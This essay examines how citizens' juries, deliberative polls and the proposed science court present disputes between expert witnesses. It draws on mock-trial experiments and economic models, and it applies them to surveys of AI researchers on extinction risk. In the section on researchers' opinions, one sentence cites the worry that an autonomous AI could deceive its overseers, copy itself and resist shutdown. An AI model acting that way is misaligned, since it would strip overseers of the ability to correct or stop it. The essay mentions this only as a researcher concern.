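# Opposing expert witnesses in citizen deliberation, and their use on AI extinction risk

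## The formats and the problem of a lopsided expert field

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, that learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its judgment. Governments and researchers have convened mini-publics on wind farms, nuclear waste, city air quality and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A citizens' jury is small, often 12 to 50 people, and hears and questions witnesses over several days. A citizens' assembly is larger, often 40 to 150 people, and meets over several sessions to make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample before and after small-group discussion and sessions with competing experts.

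Few of these citizens know the subject when they arrive. They learn it from briefing papers and from witnesses, meaning anyone the organisers invite to give evidence. When the experts disagree, the organisers have to decide how to present the disagreement. They can have rival experts debate each other, or sit them at one table to answer the same questions. That choice may affect both whether the citizens find out what the experts disagree about and how evenly divided they think the experts are. Both matter for the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because some prominent researchers put the chance near zero and others near certainty.

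*Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017) reviewed ten citizens' juries and similar events on energy and the environment. The most common number of witnesses was five. Some were scientists or lawyers with specialist knowledge, others spoke for interest groups, and a few were residents with direct experience of the problem. Witnesses asked to argue for one side are called advocates, and well-informed neutral witnesses help the participants interpret what the advocates say. In most cases an oversight panel decided which themes or perspectives the jury should hear, so its membership strongly influenced the evidence. In a few cases the jurors chose some or all of the witnesses.

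### Four ways to hear a dispute

In an invented example, a town wants to dose its lake with an aluminium salt that prevents algal blooms, and some residents fear for the fish. Of 100 scientists who study lakes, 90 expect the fish to survive and 10 expect most of them to die. The town draws 20 residents by lot and invites two of the scientists, Ortiz from the majority and Lind from the minority.

In the simplest format, two opposing experts speak one after the other. Ortiz describes forty lakes where the treatment worked, and then Lind describes one where it killed the trout. Each expert chooses what to cover, and the residents must work out whether the two accounts conflict. A 2016 jury on fracking in Preston, in the north of England, heard five witnesses for 15 minutes each, including one speaker for fracking and one against.

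The opponent can conduct the cross-examination, the questioning meant to test a witness's claims. For example, Lind asks Ortiz how many of the forty lakes had water as soft as the town's, and Ortiz has to answer or visibly dodge the question. Courts use this format, and so would the science court, a proposed hearing in which scientists argue as advocates over disputed facts.

Participants can also question the experts, as they usually do in citizens' juries. In a 2015 jury on electricity in New Brunswick, Canada, 12 citizens heard seven experts, who each spoke for 20 minutes and took questions for another 20. Residents will ask about what matters to them, such as whether children can swim the week after the treatment, but they are less likely than Lind to know that soft water is the weak point in Ortiz's case.

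In a joint session, the rivals sit together, answer the same questions and respond to each other. A resident asks what would kill the fish. Both scientists say that aluminium becomes toxic if the lake turns acidic. Ortiz thinks the lake holds enough natural lime to prevent that, and Lind doubts it. The residents now have the crux, which is a question whose answer would substantially change a disputant's view of the main claim. A laboratory could test the water within a week. A 1999 jury on air quality in Edinburgh brought four of its nine witnesses back for a panel discussion on the final day. Roberts and Lightbody report that in several of their cases, jurors who could question the witnesses as a panel found it easier to work out the sources of conflict. Their evidence comes from a review of case records and contact with organisers, so it does not separate the effect of the panel from other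 differences between the juries.

### Equal time and false balance

People who favour opposition expect it to expose weak claims and show participants the main point of disagreement, since nobody has more reason than Lind to look for flaws in Ortiz's argument. Others fear that it rewards performance, since Lind may simply be the better talker. Roberts and Lightbody found that a witness's affiliation and style of delivery influence how true the claims seem to jurors. They also found that conflicting evidence confuses participants, who may then spend their discussion on the competing claims and lose sight of their task, which is usually to recommend a policy rather than settle a fact.

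Equal time protects a minority that may be right. If the organisers divided half an hour in proportion to opinion, Lind would have three minutes, too few to explain why soft water matters. But a resident who sees one scientist on each side may go home believing that lake scientists are evenly split. This problem is called false balance, where a presentation makes opinion or evidence look more evenly divided than it is. Researchers have tested for the effect in experiments on climate science.

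The ten pessimists might have the better data, in which case the 90 to 10 split would be accurate about scientific opinion but misleading about the fish. Leaving out the opposing witness creates a different problem. At a climate summit in London in 2007, the British government had 20 minutes, and speakers from business, the trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each. Roberts and Lightbody record that there was no opposing argument, so the 152 citizens were in no danger of overrating the dissenters, but they also heard no witness challenge the official case.

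An organiser could keep the two speakers and also tell the residents about the 90-to-10 split. This would report the expert distribution, which is how the relevant experts' opinions on a stated claim are spread, including how many stand on each side. The split depends on which claim is stated. Suppose that half of the 90 scientists who expect the fish to survive still put the chance of a mass die-off at 5% or more. The field would then divide 90 to 10 on the claim that the fish will probably survive, but 55 to 45 on the claim that the risk is at least 5%, with Lind in the majority.

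### How AI researchers' opinions are spread

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of every human. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the main routes that worry researchers: people could use AI to design biological weapons, or an autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Surveys usually ask about a broader category, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

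The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered a question that covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

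Those figures are out of date, because AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results, and a Hungarian press account, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the extinction figures. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined (n = 1,489), 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

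The doubled median probably overstates the change. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. The researchers gave their answers in December 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests.

Set beside other answers from the same round, these figures show how far the balance moves with the claim.

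| Claim put to researchers in December 2024 | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI safety research should get more support | 72% |
| The chance of extinction or severe disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern | 46% |
| Slower AI development than at present would be best | 34% |
| The chance of extinction or severe disempowerment is at least 25% | 26% |

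The field splits almost evenly on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, and about three to one against its being above 25%, so those who think catastrophe more likely than not are at most a quarter of the sample and presumably much less. A majority sides with the worried on safety research. There was no majority on the speed of development, with 34% wanting it faster, 29% liking the current pace and 34% wanting it slower. One advocate on each side would therefore represent expert opinion fairly on some of these questions and distort it on others.

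Later panels asked different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A witness who told a jury that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe would be quoting the study correctly, but most jurors would picture something far worse than the experts had rated.

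In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank as a priority with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability either, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it without contradiction.

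Individual estimates are the most quoted and the hardest to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, is listed at 10 to 20%. The list draws on secondary collections, and the people on it do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is listed at 10 to 25%, but he told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Even the same figure can mean different things. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use a number like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

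### Whose opinions count

All these distributions depend on whom the surveyors asked. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio.hu, the surveyors warn that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

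For people who are worried about extinction, that is a serious gap. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and works closer to the newest systems than most academics do, said in September 2026 that he puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Worried people also suspect bias among the researchers who do reply. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that people who chose a career in AI may be inclined to play down its dangers, though they allow that a better grasp of the technical difficulties could push estimates the other way. Soares is not neutral, since he co-wrote a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, similarly points out that expert surveys may over-represent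 researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Sceptics have the opposite complaint. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the 2023 question promotes the idea of an existential threat. Wording does matter in these surveys. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the extinction results do not vary that much, since four differently worded questions in 2023 produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. This is a good reply to the charge that one phrase produced the result, but a weaker reply to the sceptics' main point, because all four questions presented an extremely bad outcome and asked respondents how likely it was.

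A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers a more open question. Karanam, describing the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that most are not concerned. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio.hu. The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation, which is already here, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Jurors would think the worried researchers were a fringe if they heard only the 3% figure, or half the field if they heard only the 51% figure.

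Some experts decline to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, is before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group replied that far too little is known to make an estimate. An organiser who invites one advocate for each side leaves out that last group, unless a neutral witness presents its view.

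## The science court proposal

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American engineer, proposed the science court in 1967 for government decisions that combine disputed facts with political or moral choices. Officials often have to make such decisions before scientists agree, and at the time they usually got their facts from an advisory committee. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often started with fixed opinions and were not accountable to the public. He wanted scientists to examine the facts apart from the political question (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Some would argue the case, and others would judge it and publish their findings. In 1975 he added a standing group of judges and cross-examination by the opposing advocate.

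Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, independently arrived at nearly the same idea and published it in 1973, after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation. Scientists in such disputes were then relying partly on how many colleagues agreed with them. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls a New York Times advertisement that listed hundreds of scientists against nuclear power, and another, on a different day, that listed hundreds in favour. A reader who saw both would not have learned what the scientists disagreed about.

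In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. The task force published a detailed procedure in the journal *Science* that August and defended it a month later in Leesburg, Virginia, before about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters. Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but people kept using "science court", a journalist's earlier nickname.

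### How a case would run

A case would start with an issue that the government had to decide and on which experts disagreed about the facts. Interested groups would apply to argue one side or the other, and the court would choose between them roughly as a government agency chooses a contractor. The task force called the winning applicants case managers. It suggested that the National Science Foundation, which funds research for the American government, pay for the first case.

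The judges would be established scientists from fields next to the disputed one. A case on radiation and cancer might go to chemists and statisticians, but not to researchers who studied the effects of radiation. The task force hoped that such judges would understand the evidence without having a stake in the answer. A referee would keep order. The task force wanted a scientist in this role too, with a lawyer as adviser, so that scientists kept control of the procedure (Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*).

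Before the hearing, the case managers would exchange lists of the factual claims on which their cases rested. Each would then accept or challenge the other's claims one by one. The accepted claims would go straight into the final report, so the procedure could produce something useful before anyone had argued in front of a judge. Mazur considers this the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals.

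Only the challenged claims would go to a public hearing, where each case manager would present evidence and cross-examine the other. The judges would then publish a report that listed the claims both sides accepted, gave findings on disputed claims where the evidence allowed, and identified claims that nobody could yet settle. The judges could also suggest research that might settle those claims.

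The task force confined the court to facts because it did not want scientific advisers to impose their values on everyone else. Mazur had made the same point about nuclear power in 1973, arguing that scientists may be able to say how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but have no special wisdom about how many a society should accept in exchange for electricity. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, therefore ruled out any policy recommendations.

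He also treated every finding as valid only until new evidence arose. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", because scientific opinion changes from year to year. It wanted to give officials who could not wait a defensible account of what scientists knew at the time.

### A dispute over power lines

Nobody ever ran the full procedure on a major national dispute, but Mazur took one case through the exchange of claims. The case was a dispute in New York State over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harmed people. When he contacted the leading scientists on each side, he found that they had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements with each other.

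Mazur acted as referee. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and believed that the fields were hazardous, gave him a list of factual claims. He sent it to the scientists who defended the lines, and they replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list to address these criticisms. The defenders thought the new version stated the disputed facts much better, though they suggested further changes. Mazur stopped there because he had only wanted to find out whether the factual issues could be isolated.

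The lake example from the previous section shows why the rewriting matters. Lind might first claim that the treatment kills fish, and Ortiz could point to forty lakes where it did not. She might then claim that the planned dose would make this lake acidic enough to kill trout. Ortiz would have to say whether he disagrees, and a laboratory could test the water. The second claim is narrower and more useful to the residents, and Lind gets to it because Ortiz, who knows the subject, rejected the first.

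If Mazur had continued, the two sides would have cross-examined each other on the remaining disputes and the judges would have ruled on them. But he came to doubt that judges would have much to do. In the power line case, one side discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position, and some disputes disappeared once a claim was made less extreme or more specific. The few scientific disagreements that remained could not be resolved at the time, usually because nobody had suitable data. The same was true in the other cases he knew of. Mazur concluded that if judges would only report that a question had no answer yet, the court could do without them and become a form of mediation.

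Field is less sure. He agrees that opponents often settle when they prepare for a confrontation, because that is when they notice the weak points in their own case. But people who benefit from the status quo have little reason to bargain unless they might lose something. A third party with the power to declare the evidence inadequate could give them a reason.

Mazur's account suggests that setting experts against each other can uncover what they really disagree about, although the useful part was done in writing, before any cross-examination. Mazur had also designed and refereed the exercise he was assessing, and he stopped it after one revision.

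The procedure does much less to prevent false balance. A science court on the lake would give Ortiz and Lind one case each, and its report would not state how expert opinion is divided. Judges would reduce the problem whenever they could rule a claim wrong. If the organisers dropped the judges, as Mazur suggests, readers would see only a list of disputes with the two sides' positions next to each other.

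### Who chooses the question

Critics attacked the separation of facts from values before the Leesburg meeting. The physicist Barry Casper argued that deciding which factual questions are significant generally depends on political and value judgments. He added that the separation would be undesirable even if it were possible, because a technical question only becomes important when people care about its consequences. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied scientific controversies, thought that separation could work for simple matters of measurement, but that these either caused little controversy or already had adequate procedures.

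Mazur calls the objection a red herring. He concedes that all human discourse involves evaluation, but says he only needs to remove the values that divide the two sides. For example, when chemicals leaked from a waste dump at Love Canal, in New York State, people could ask whether the chemicals had made the neighbours ill without first deciding what anyone owed them. Kantrowitz ran university hearings on Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and Mazur reports that participants had no serious trouble keeping policy out of the discussion.

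This answers the claim that people cannot state a factual question separately, but not Casper's point about who chooses the question. That issue became the main difficulty when Minnesota tried to hold a science court.

Two electricity cooperatives wanted to run a 400-kilovolt line from a coal plant in North Dakota to the outskirts of Minneapolis, across the land of 476 owners in Minnesota. Many farmers objected to the route, the cost, the loss of good farmland and the possible health effects. Early in 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court, and a mediator opened negotiations. According to a chronology in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981), the state's supreme court ruled for the cooperatives in September, and building began in Minnesota on 1 November. The opponents agreed to demand a science court only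 on 15 December, and five days later they decided to refuse one unless construction stopped.

The governor's plan covered health and safety. According to the magazine Rain, more than 6,500 people gathered the following spring to demand that the court also consider whether the line was needed, and that construction stop while it heard testimony. The court never met. By the end of June 1979, vandals had damaged about 5,500 of the line's insulators, mostly with gunfire.

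A finding that the line was safe would have answered only one of the farmers' objections, and a finding that it was dangerous might have come after the towers were up. The opponents' decision to reject the terms was therefore understandable, but because they refused, the case provides no evidence on how well opposing experts would have explained the health question.

Most of the people who drew lessons from the dispute had taken part in it. Casper concluded that it showed the science court concept had failed. Tripp, a farmer who had gone to jail over the line, mentions in *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980) that she and Casper ran together against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary and won 20% of the vote. Robert Banks, who wrote the state health department's study of the line, reached a more limited conclusion. He argues in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980) that a science court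 could help with narrow regulatory questions that divide scientists, but that it stops being effective once the controversy has reached the public.

Kantrowitz replied that Minnesota had never used the procedure and that the dispute was too far advanced when the governor suggested it. He said the threat of a science court had brought together the opposing sides in a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies then changed their official recommendation. He also said a federal energy agency had used a version of the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Both accounts come from the idea's chief promoter, but they fit Banks's view that the procedure suits technical questions with a small audience.

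A national trial had meanwhile lost its political support. The leaders of 28 scientific organisations had backed one by January 1977. Jimmy Carter had endorsed the general idea during his presidential campaign, but he had other scientific priorities once in office. Kantrowitz later complained that politicians promised a science court as candidates but lost interest once elected, because it would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked.

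Mazur noticed a similar calculation among the scientists. In every case he knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be pushed into it. He took this as a sign that the disputes were more political than scientific. For an organiser, this means that which experts turn up may depend on who has most to gain from the publicity.

### Letting citizens set the weights

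The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman also wanted to separate facts from values, but they thought opposing advocates were the wrong people to do it. In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), they described a method they had used in Denver. The city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, because their existing ammunition did not reliably stop an attacker. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it.

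The experts were arguing about which bullet was best, which depends both on ballistics and on how much an officer's safety should count against a suspect's injuries. Hammond and Adelman separated these two questions. City officials and others with an interest in the decision said how much weight they gave to stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. The experts rated 80 bullets on the same three qualities, without being asked which bullet the police should use. For each bullet, the researchers then multiplied the experts' rating on each quality by the weight the first group gave it, and added up the results.

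The experts' ratings showed that bullets with more stopping power did not always cause worse injuries, although people in the public debate had assumed they must. The analysis identified a bullet that stopped people more reliably than the one the police were using and was no more likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it.

This answers part of Casper's objection, because the people with political authority choose what matters before the experts rate anything. In a citizens' jury, residents could decide how to weigh clear water against dead fish, and scientists could estimate how much of each to expect. But the method works best when the experts' estimates are close enough to combine. Estimates of AI extinction risk are so far apart that an average would hide the disagreement the citizens had met to understand.

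### Scientists as adversaries

Several lawyers thought that adversarial procedure, which was borrowed from their own profession, would distort science. Abraham Sofaer called it "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, since its rules exist to make a hearing fair. Richard Talbott, who was also a trained physiologist, argued that scientists do not establish facts this way. He added that any judge competent to follow a technical dispute would probably already have a firm view of it.

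Field, who was a witness at Leesburg and remained sympathetic to the idea, adds that most scientists would dread cross-examination and that listeners can learn little about a scientific claim from a witness's manner. Trial-type hearings can also be slow. American regulators once held one to decide whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. It lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript.

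Mazur originally argued that opposing experts would each push their position to an extreme, which would make the difference between them easier to see. Kantrowitz wanted opposition for a different reason. He thought that any scientist who tells the public about facts relevant to policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents as well as from the public. That is a good reason to include an opponent, but it does not require the opponent to behave like a barrister. Participants in the university hearings on Love Canal and missile defence behaved as they would in a college seminar, and Mazur thinks the hearings worked well.

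In the 1990s the Federation of American Scientists organised a science court to advise the World Bank on a policy related to global warming. The geographer Robert Kates took part. In *Science Court*, a letter to The Scientist, he writes that he came away "much discouraged" and comments on the proceedings' litigious, adversarial nature. This is one person's reaction, but Kates had thought Kantrowitz's early proposals interesting and worth trying. Together with Mazur's friendlier cases, his account suggests that the tone of the questioning matters at least as much as the presence of two sides.

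### Authority and a later redesign

Critics also objected that the court would be authoritarian, and its name made this objection worse. They spoke of a supreme court of science and compared it with the Church's treatment of Galileo. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the proposal as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Nelkin expected readers to take the judges' findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications, and some feared that funders would stop supporting researchers whose side had lost.

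The task force could reply that the court had no legal power, made no recommendations and would revise its findings when new evidence arrived. Eugene Garfield, who founded The Scientist, doubted that this would limit its influence. In *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (1989), he points out that an official verdict on the facts might carry more weight than the court intended and shape the political debate. But if people felt free to ignore the verdict, the court would be just another advisory panel. He also observed that the hardest disputes usually concern probabilities, where values are more likely to affect the experts' judgment. This applies to any verdict on the chance of human extinction.

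Like Mazur, Garfield doubted that the court needed judges. His reason was that the public can reach an informed and balanced judgment after hearing both sides from scientists. If he is right, the citizens in a mini-public could replace the judges, provided that somebody still made the experts exchange and narrow their claims first.

Later versions applied the idea to law rather than politics. Jurs wants a specialised federal court for lawsuits that depend on complex science. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) also proposes one, and illustrates the need for it with the case of Sally Clark, an English lawyer whose two baby sons died. A paediatrician told her jury that the odds of two cot deaths in one family were 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied 1 in 8,543 by itself, which is only correct if the two deaths are independent, but shared genes or surroundings could make a second death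 more likely after a first. Neither the lawyers nor the judge noticed the mistake at trial, and Clark spent more than three years in prison before an appeal court overturned her conviction.

Sevier thinks earlier science courts were unpopular because their designers, though they may have aimed for accuracy, gave people too little sense of being heard. On his account, people have to believe that a court gets decisions right, which he calls decisional accuracy, and feel that they have a voice in the proceedings, which he calls procedural legitimacy.

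His own design combines the adversarial approach, in which the parties present and contest the evidence, with the inquisitorial approach, in which the court leads the inquiry. In a series of psychological experiments, he compared it with other proposals for improving scientific evidence. Litigants preferred the redesigned court by a statistically significant margin and rated it higher on accuracy and legitimacy.

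This is some evidence against the view that people will reject any science court as authoritarian. It also suggests that organisers can add neutral questioning to a contest between experts without making the parties feel unheard. But the experiments measured whether litigants thought the court would be accurate, which doesn't show that it would make fewer mistakes. They also concerned lawsuits, where the parties have a personal stake and a judge must reach a decision. Most citizens in a mini-public aren't trying to win a case and don't have to rule on the science.

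## Mock trials and laboratory debates with opposing experts

People who argued about the science court mostly relied on a few hearings they had watched or taken part in. In a laboratory, researchers can decide in advance which side has the better evidence and then measure how much of it reaches the people deciding the case. Psychologists studying trials were already doing this in the early 1970s.

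### Lopsided evidence in a mock case

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in an invented criminal case. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him. The question was whether Adams had used more force than he needed. Eight other law students had already rated how much the facts of the case helped either man.

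The students sat in separate cubicles and bought facts from the experimenter over five rounds. Each fact cost more points than the one before, and the students believed their pay depended partly on how many points they had left. The cost in points imitated the time and effort of a real investigation. Afterwards, the students chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half of the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Some students believed that the opposing lawyer was partisan, and others believed that the opposing lawyer was neutral. The experimenters arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student bought during the investigation to help that student's side.

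Partisans with the weaker case searched hardest. Those with only 25% of the facts in their favour bought an average of 27.5 facts when they faced another partisan, while those with 75% in their favour bought 17. Neutral students bought between 19 and 24 facts in every condition. Partisans reported almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas neutral students reported facts for each side in roughly the proportions they had found.

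The experimenters then paired the students to work out what evidence a judge would receive from both lawyers together. When the evidence split 25 to 75, two neutral lawyers presented it at about 25 to 75, but two partisans presented it at about 36 to 64. When the evidence was balanced, two partisans hardly distorted it.

A rough calculation suggests the distortion arose because the weaker side's lawyer bought more facts. A quarter of that lawyer's 27.5 facts is about 7, and three quarters of the other lawyer's 17 is about 13, which gives a split of 35 to 65. If both lawyers had bought the same number of facts, the judge would have seen the true split of 25 to 75, even though both hid the facts that hurt their side.

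A partisan lawyer who faced a neutral one gained an advantage regardless of how the evidence was split. When the evidence was balanced, the judge received a 60 to 40 split in the partisan's favour. When it already favoured the partisan by 75 to 25, the judge received 88 to 12. An organiser who pairs an advocate for one side with a neutral scientist, rather than an opposing advocate, should expect a similar tilt.

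When both lawyers are partisan, the weaker side gets more help, which Lind and colleagues saw as a benefit. The first evidence found may be unrepresentative, and a losing lawyer has a reason to keep looking. But if the early evidence was representative, the judge never sees the full strength of the better case. Opposition also didn't produce more evidence overall, since every kind of pair presented between 18 and 21 different facts on average. The experimenters measured only what the lawyers handed over, not what a judge would have concluded from it.

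### When rivals reveal the truth

Economists have studied when rivals will reveal everything a listener needs. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts considered witnesses who want to influence a decision and whose information the listener can verify. Such witnesses can leave facts out but gain nothing by lying.

Suppose Ortiz, who supports treating the lake, knows its water is soft and would rather not mention it. A resident who knows that soft water matters can take Ortiz's silence as a sign that the water is soft, because Ortiz would have been glad to report hard water. A listener who knows which facts are relevant and what the witness wants may therefore not need a second witness.

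Most residents don't know that the hardness of the water matters, so they can't infer anything from Ortiz's silence. An opponent who wants to stop the treatment has a reason to show them the water test. If the test had favoured the treatment, Ortiz would have shown it to them. Either way, the residents learn the result, even if they didn't know what to ask.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, this result requires at least one witness to want the listener to know the facts, whatever they turn out to be. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between witnesses isn't generally enough when the listener is naive or badly informed, but that it can make up for the listener's lack of knowledge if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed.

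Two experts can disagree about a conclusion and still share an interest. If both lake scientists built their careers on fish surveys that miss half of the dead fish, neither gains by telling the residents about the flaw. Two AI researchers who disagree about extinction might both want the audience to think AI research is important. An organiser can guard against this by inviting someone from outside the field, or a neutral witness with no stake in the field's reputation.

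The organiser could also replace the advocates with one neutral investigator. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compared the two approaches in a mathematical model. Advocates did better even when the neutral investigator was, on average, as well informed as the two sides. The advantage came from the burden of proof, which lets an arbitrator decide in advance who loses if the evidence is insufficient.

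For example, the company that sells the lake treatment probably has records of what happened in earlier lakes. The residents could announce that they will assume the worst and decide the point against the company if it doesn't produce fish counts. An investigator who searches alone and finds no fish counts can't tell whether the company is hiding bad results or nobody ever counted the fish.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system was always more accurate. In their model, advocates have better information and each presents the most favourable evidence it can find, so the court has to work from the difference between two extremes. A neutral investigator instead averages the available evidence.

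Shin's argument depends on someone assigning the burden of proof sensibly, and mini-publics rarely have a rule for this. On AI extinction risk, some people think developers should have to show that a system is safe, while others think those who predict disaster should have to prove their case. The choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so experts can't settle it for the jurors.

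### Eighty items against twenty

The disclosure argument also holds only if each side has enough time to present everything that helps it. In an invented example, scientists have published 100 equally good studies of the lake treatment. The fish survived in 80 and died in 20. Each side gets the same amount of time and presents only the studies that support it.

If each side has time for 10 studies, the residents see 10 against 10, and with time for 20 each they still see an even split. With time for 40 each, the weaker side runs out after 20, so the residents see 40 against 20. They see the full 80 against 20 only if each side has time for 80. A neutral witness who picked 20 of the 100 studies at random would present, on average, 16 from the stronger side and 4 from the weaker side.

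Short, equal slots therefore make any dispute look even if the weaker side can fill its time. This is a larger distortion than the law students produced. They paid for each fact but had no time limit, so the side with the better case could still present more evidence.

The quality of the evidence can also help listeners tell which side is stronger. Suppose instead that the quality of the studies is spread evenly from 0 to 100 on both sides, and that each side presents its best 10. The stronger side has more studies to choose from, so its 10 would average about 93 and the weaker side's about 74. Residents who can recognise a good study would notice the difference even though both sides presented the same number. An organiser could also ask each witness how many supporting studies they left out.

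### A strong expert against a weak one

Researchers have used mock juries to test whether lay people can recognise the better study. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, played a recorded civil trial to 192 students, divided into 32 juries of six. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his colon cancer. The expert on each side presented a study of rats, and the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

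The better study had a control group, used realistic doses and had passed peer review. The other had no control group, used less realistic doses and had not passed peer review. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the better study. They varied which side had that study, so that students who simply sympathised with the worker would not look accurate.

All the students heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The students gave a verdict and said how confident they were, discussed the case for up to half an hour, then answered again.

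Students who heard about the flaws were more confident in the accurate verdict. The students also rated each expert's credibility on a scale from 1 to 6. Before the discussion, those who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally, with 4.52 for the strong expert and 4.45 for the weak one. After the discussion, the ratings were 5.07 and 3.52. These students had learned to tell the experts apart and had not become suspicious of both.

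The other students had heard only about credentials, fees and past testimony. They first rated the weak expert slightly higher, at 4.88 against 4.64, but ended up rating the strong expert higher, at 4.76 against 4.36. That gap was much smaller than among the students who had heard about the flaws.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion made verdicts more accurate only when the students had heard about the flaws. Their averages support this less clearly than the credibility ratings do. On a 22-point scale that combined the verdict with the student's confidence, students who had heard about the flaws and students who hadn't both improved by about 1.2 points. The difference appears in a statistical model that also accounts for how much each student enjoys thinking hard (called "need for cognition"). In that model, students who were low on this trait and hadn't heard about the flaws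 became less accurate after discussing the case, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

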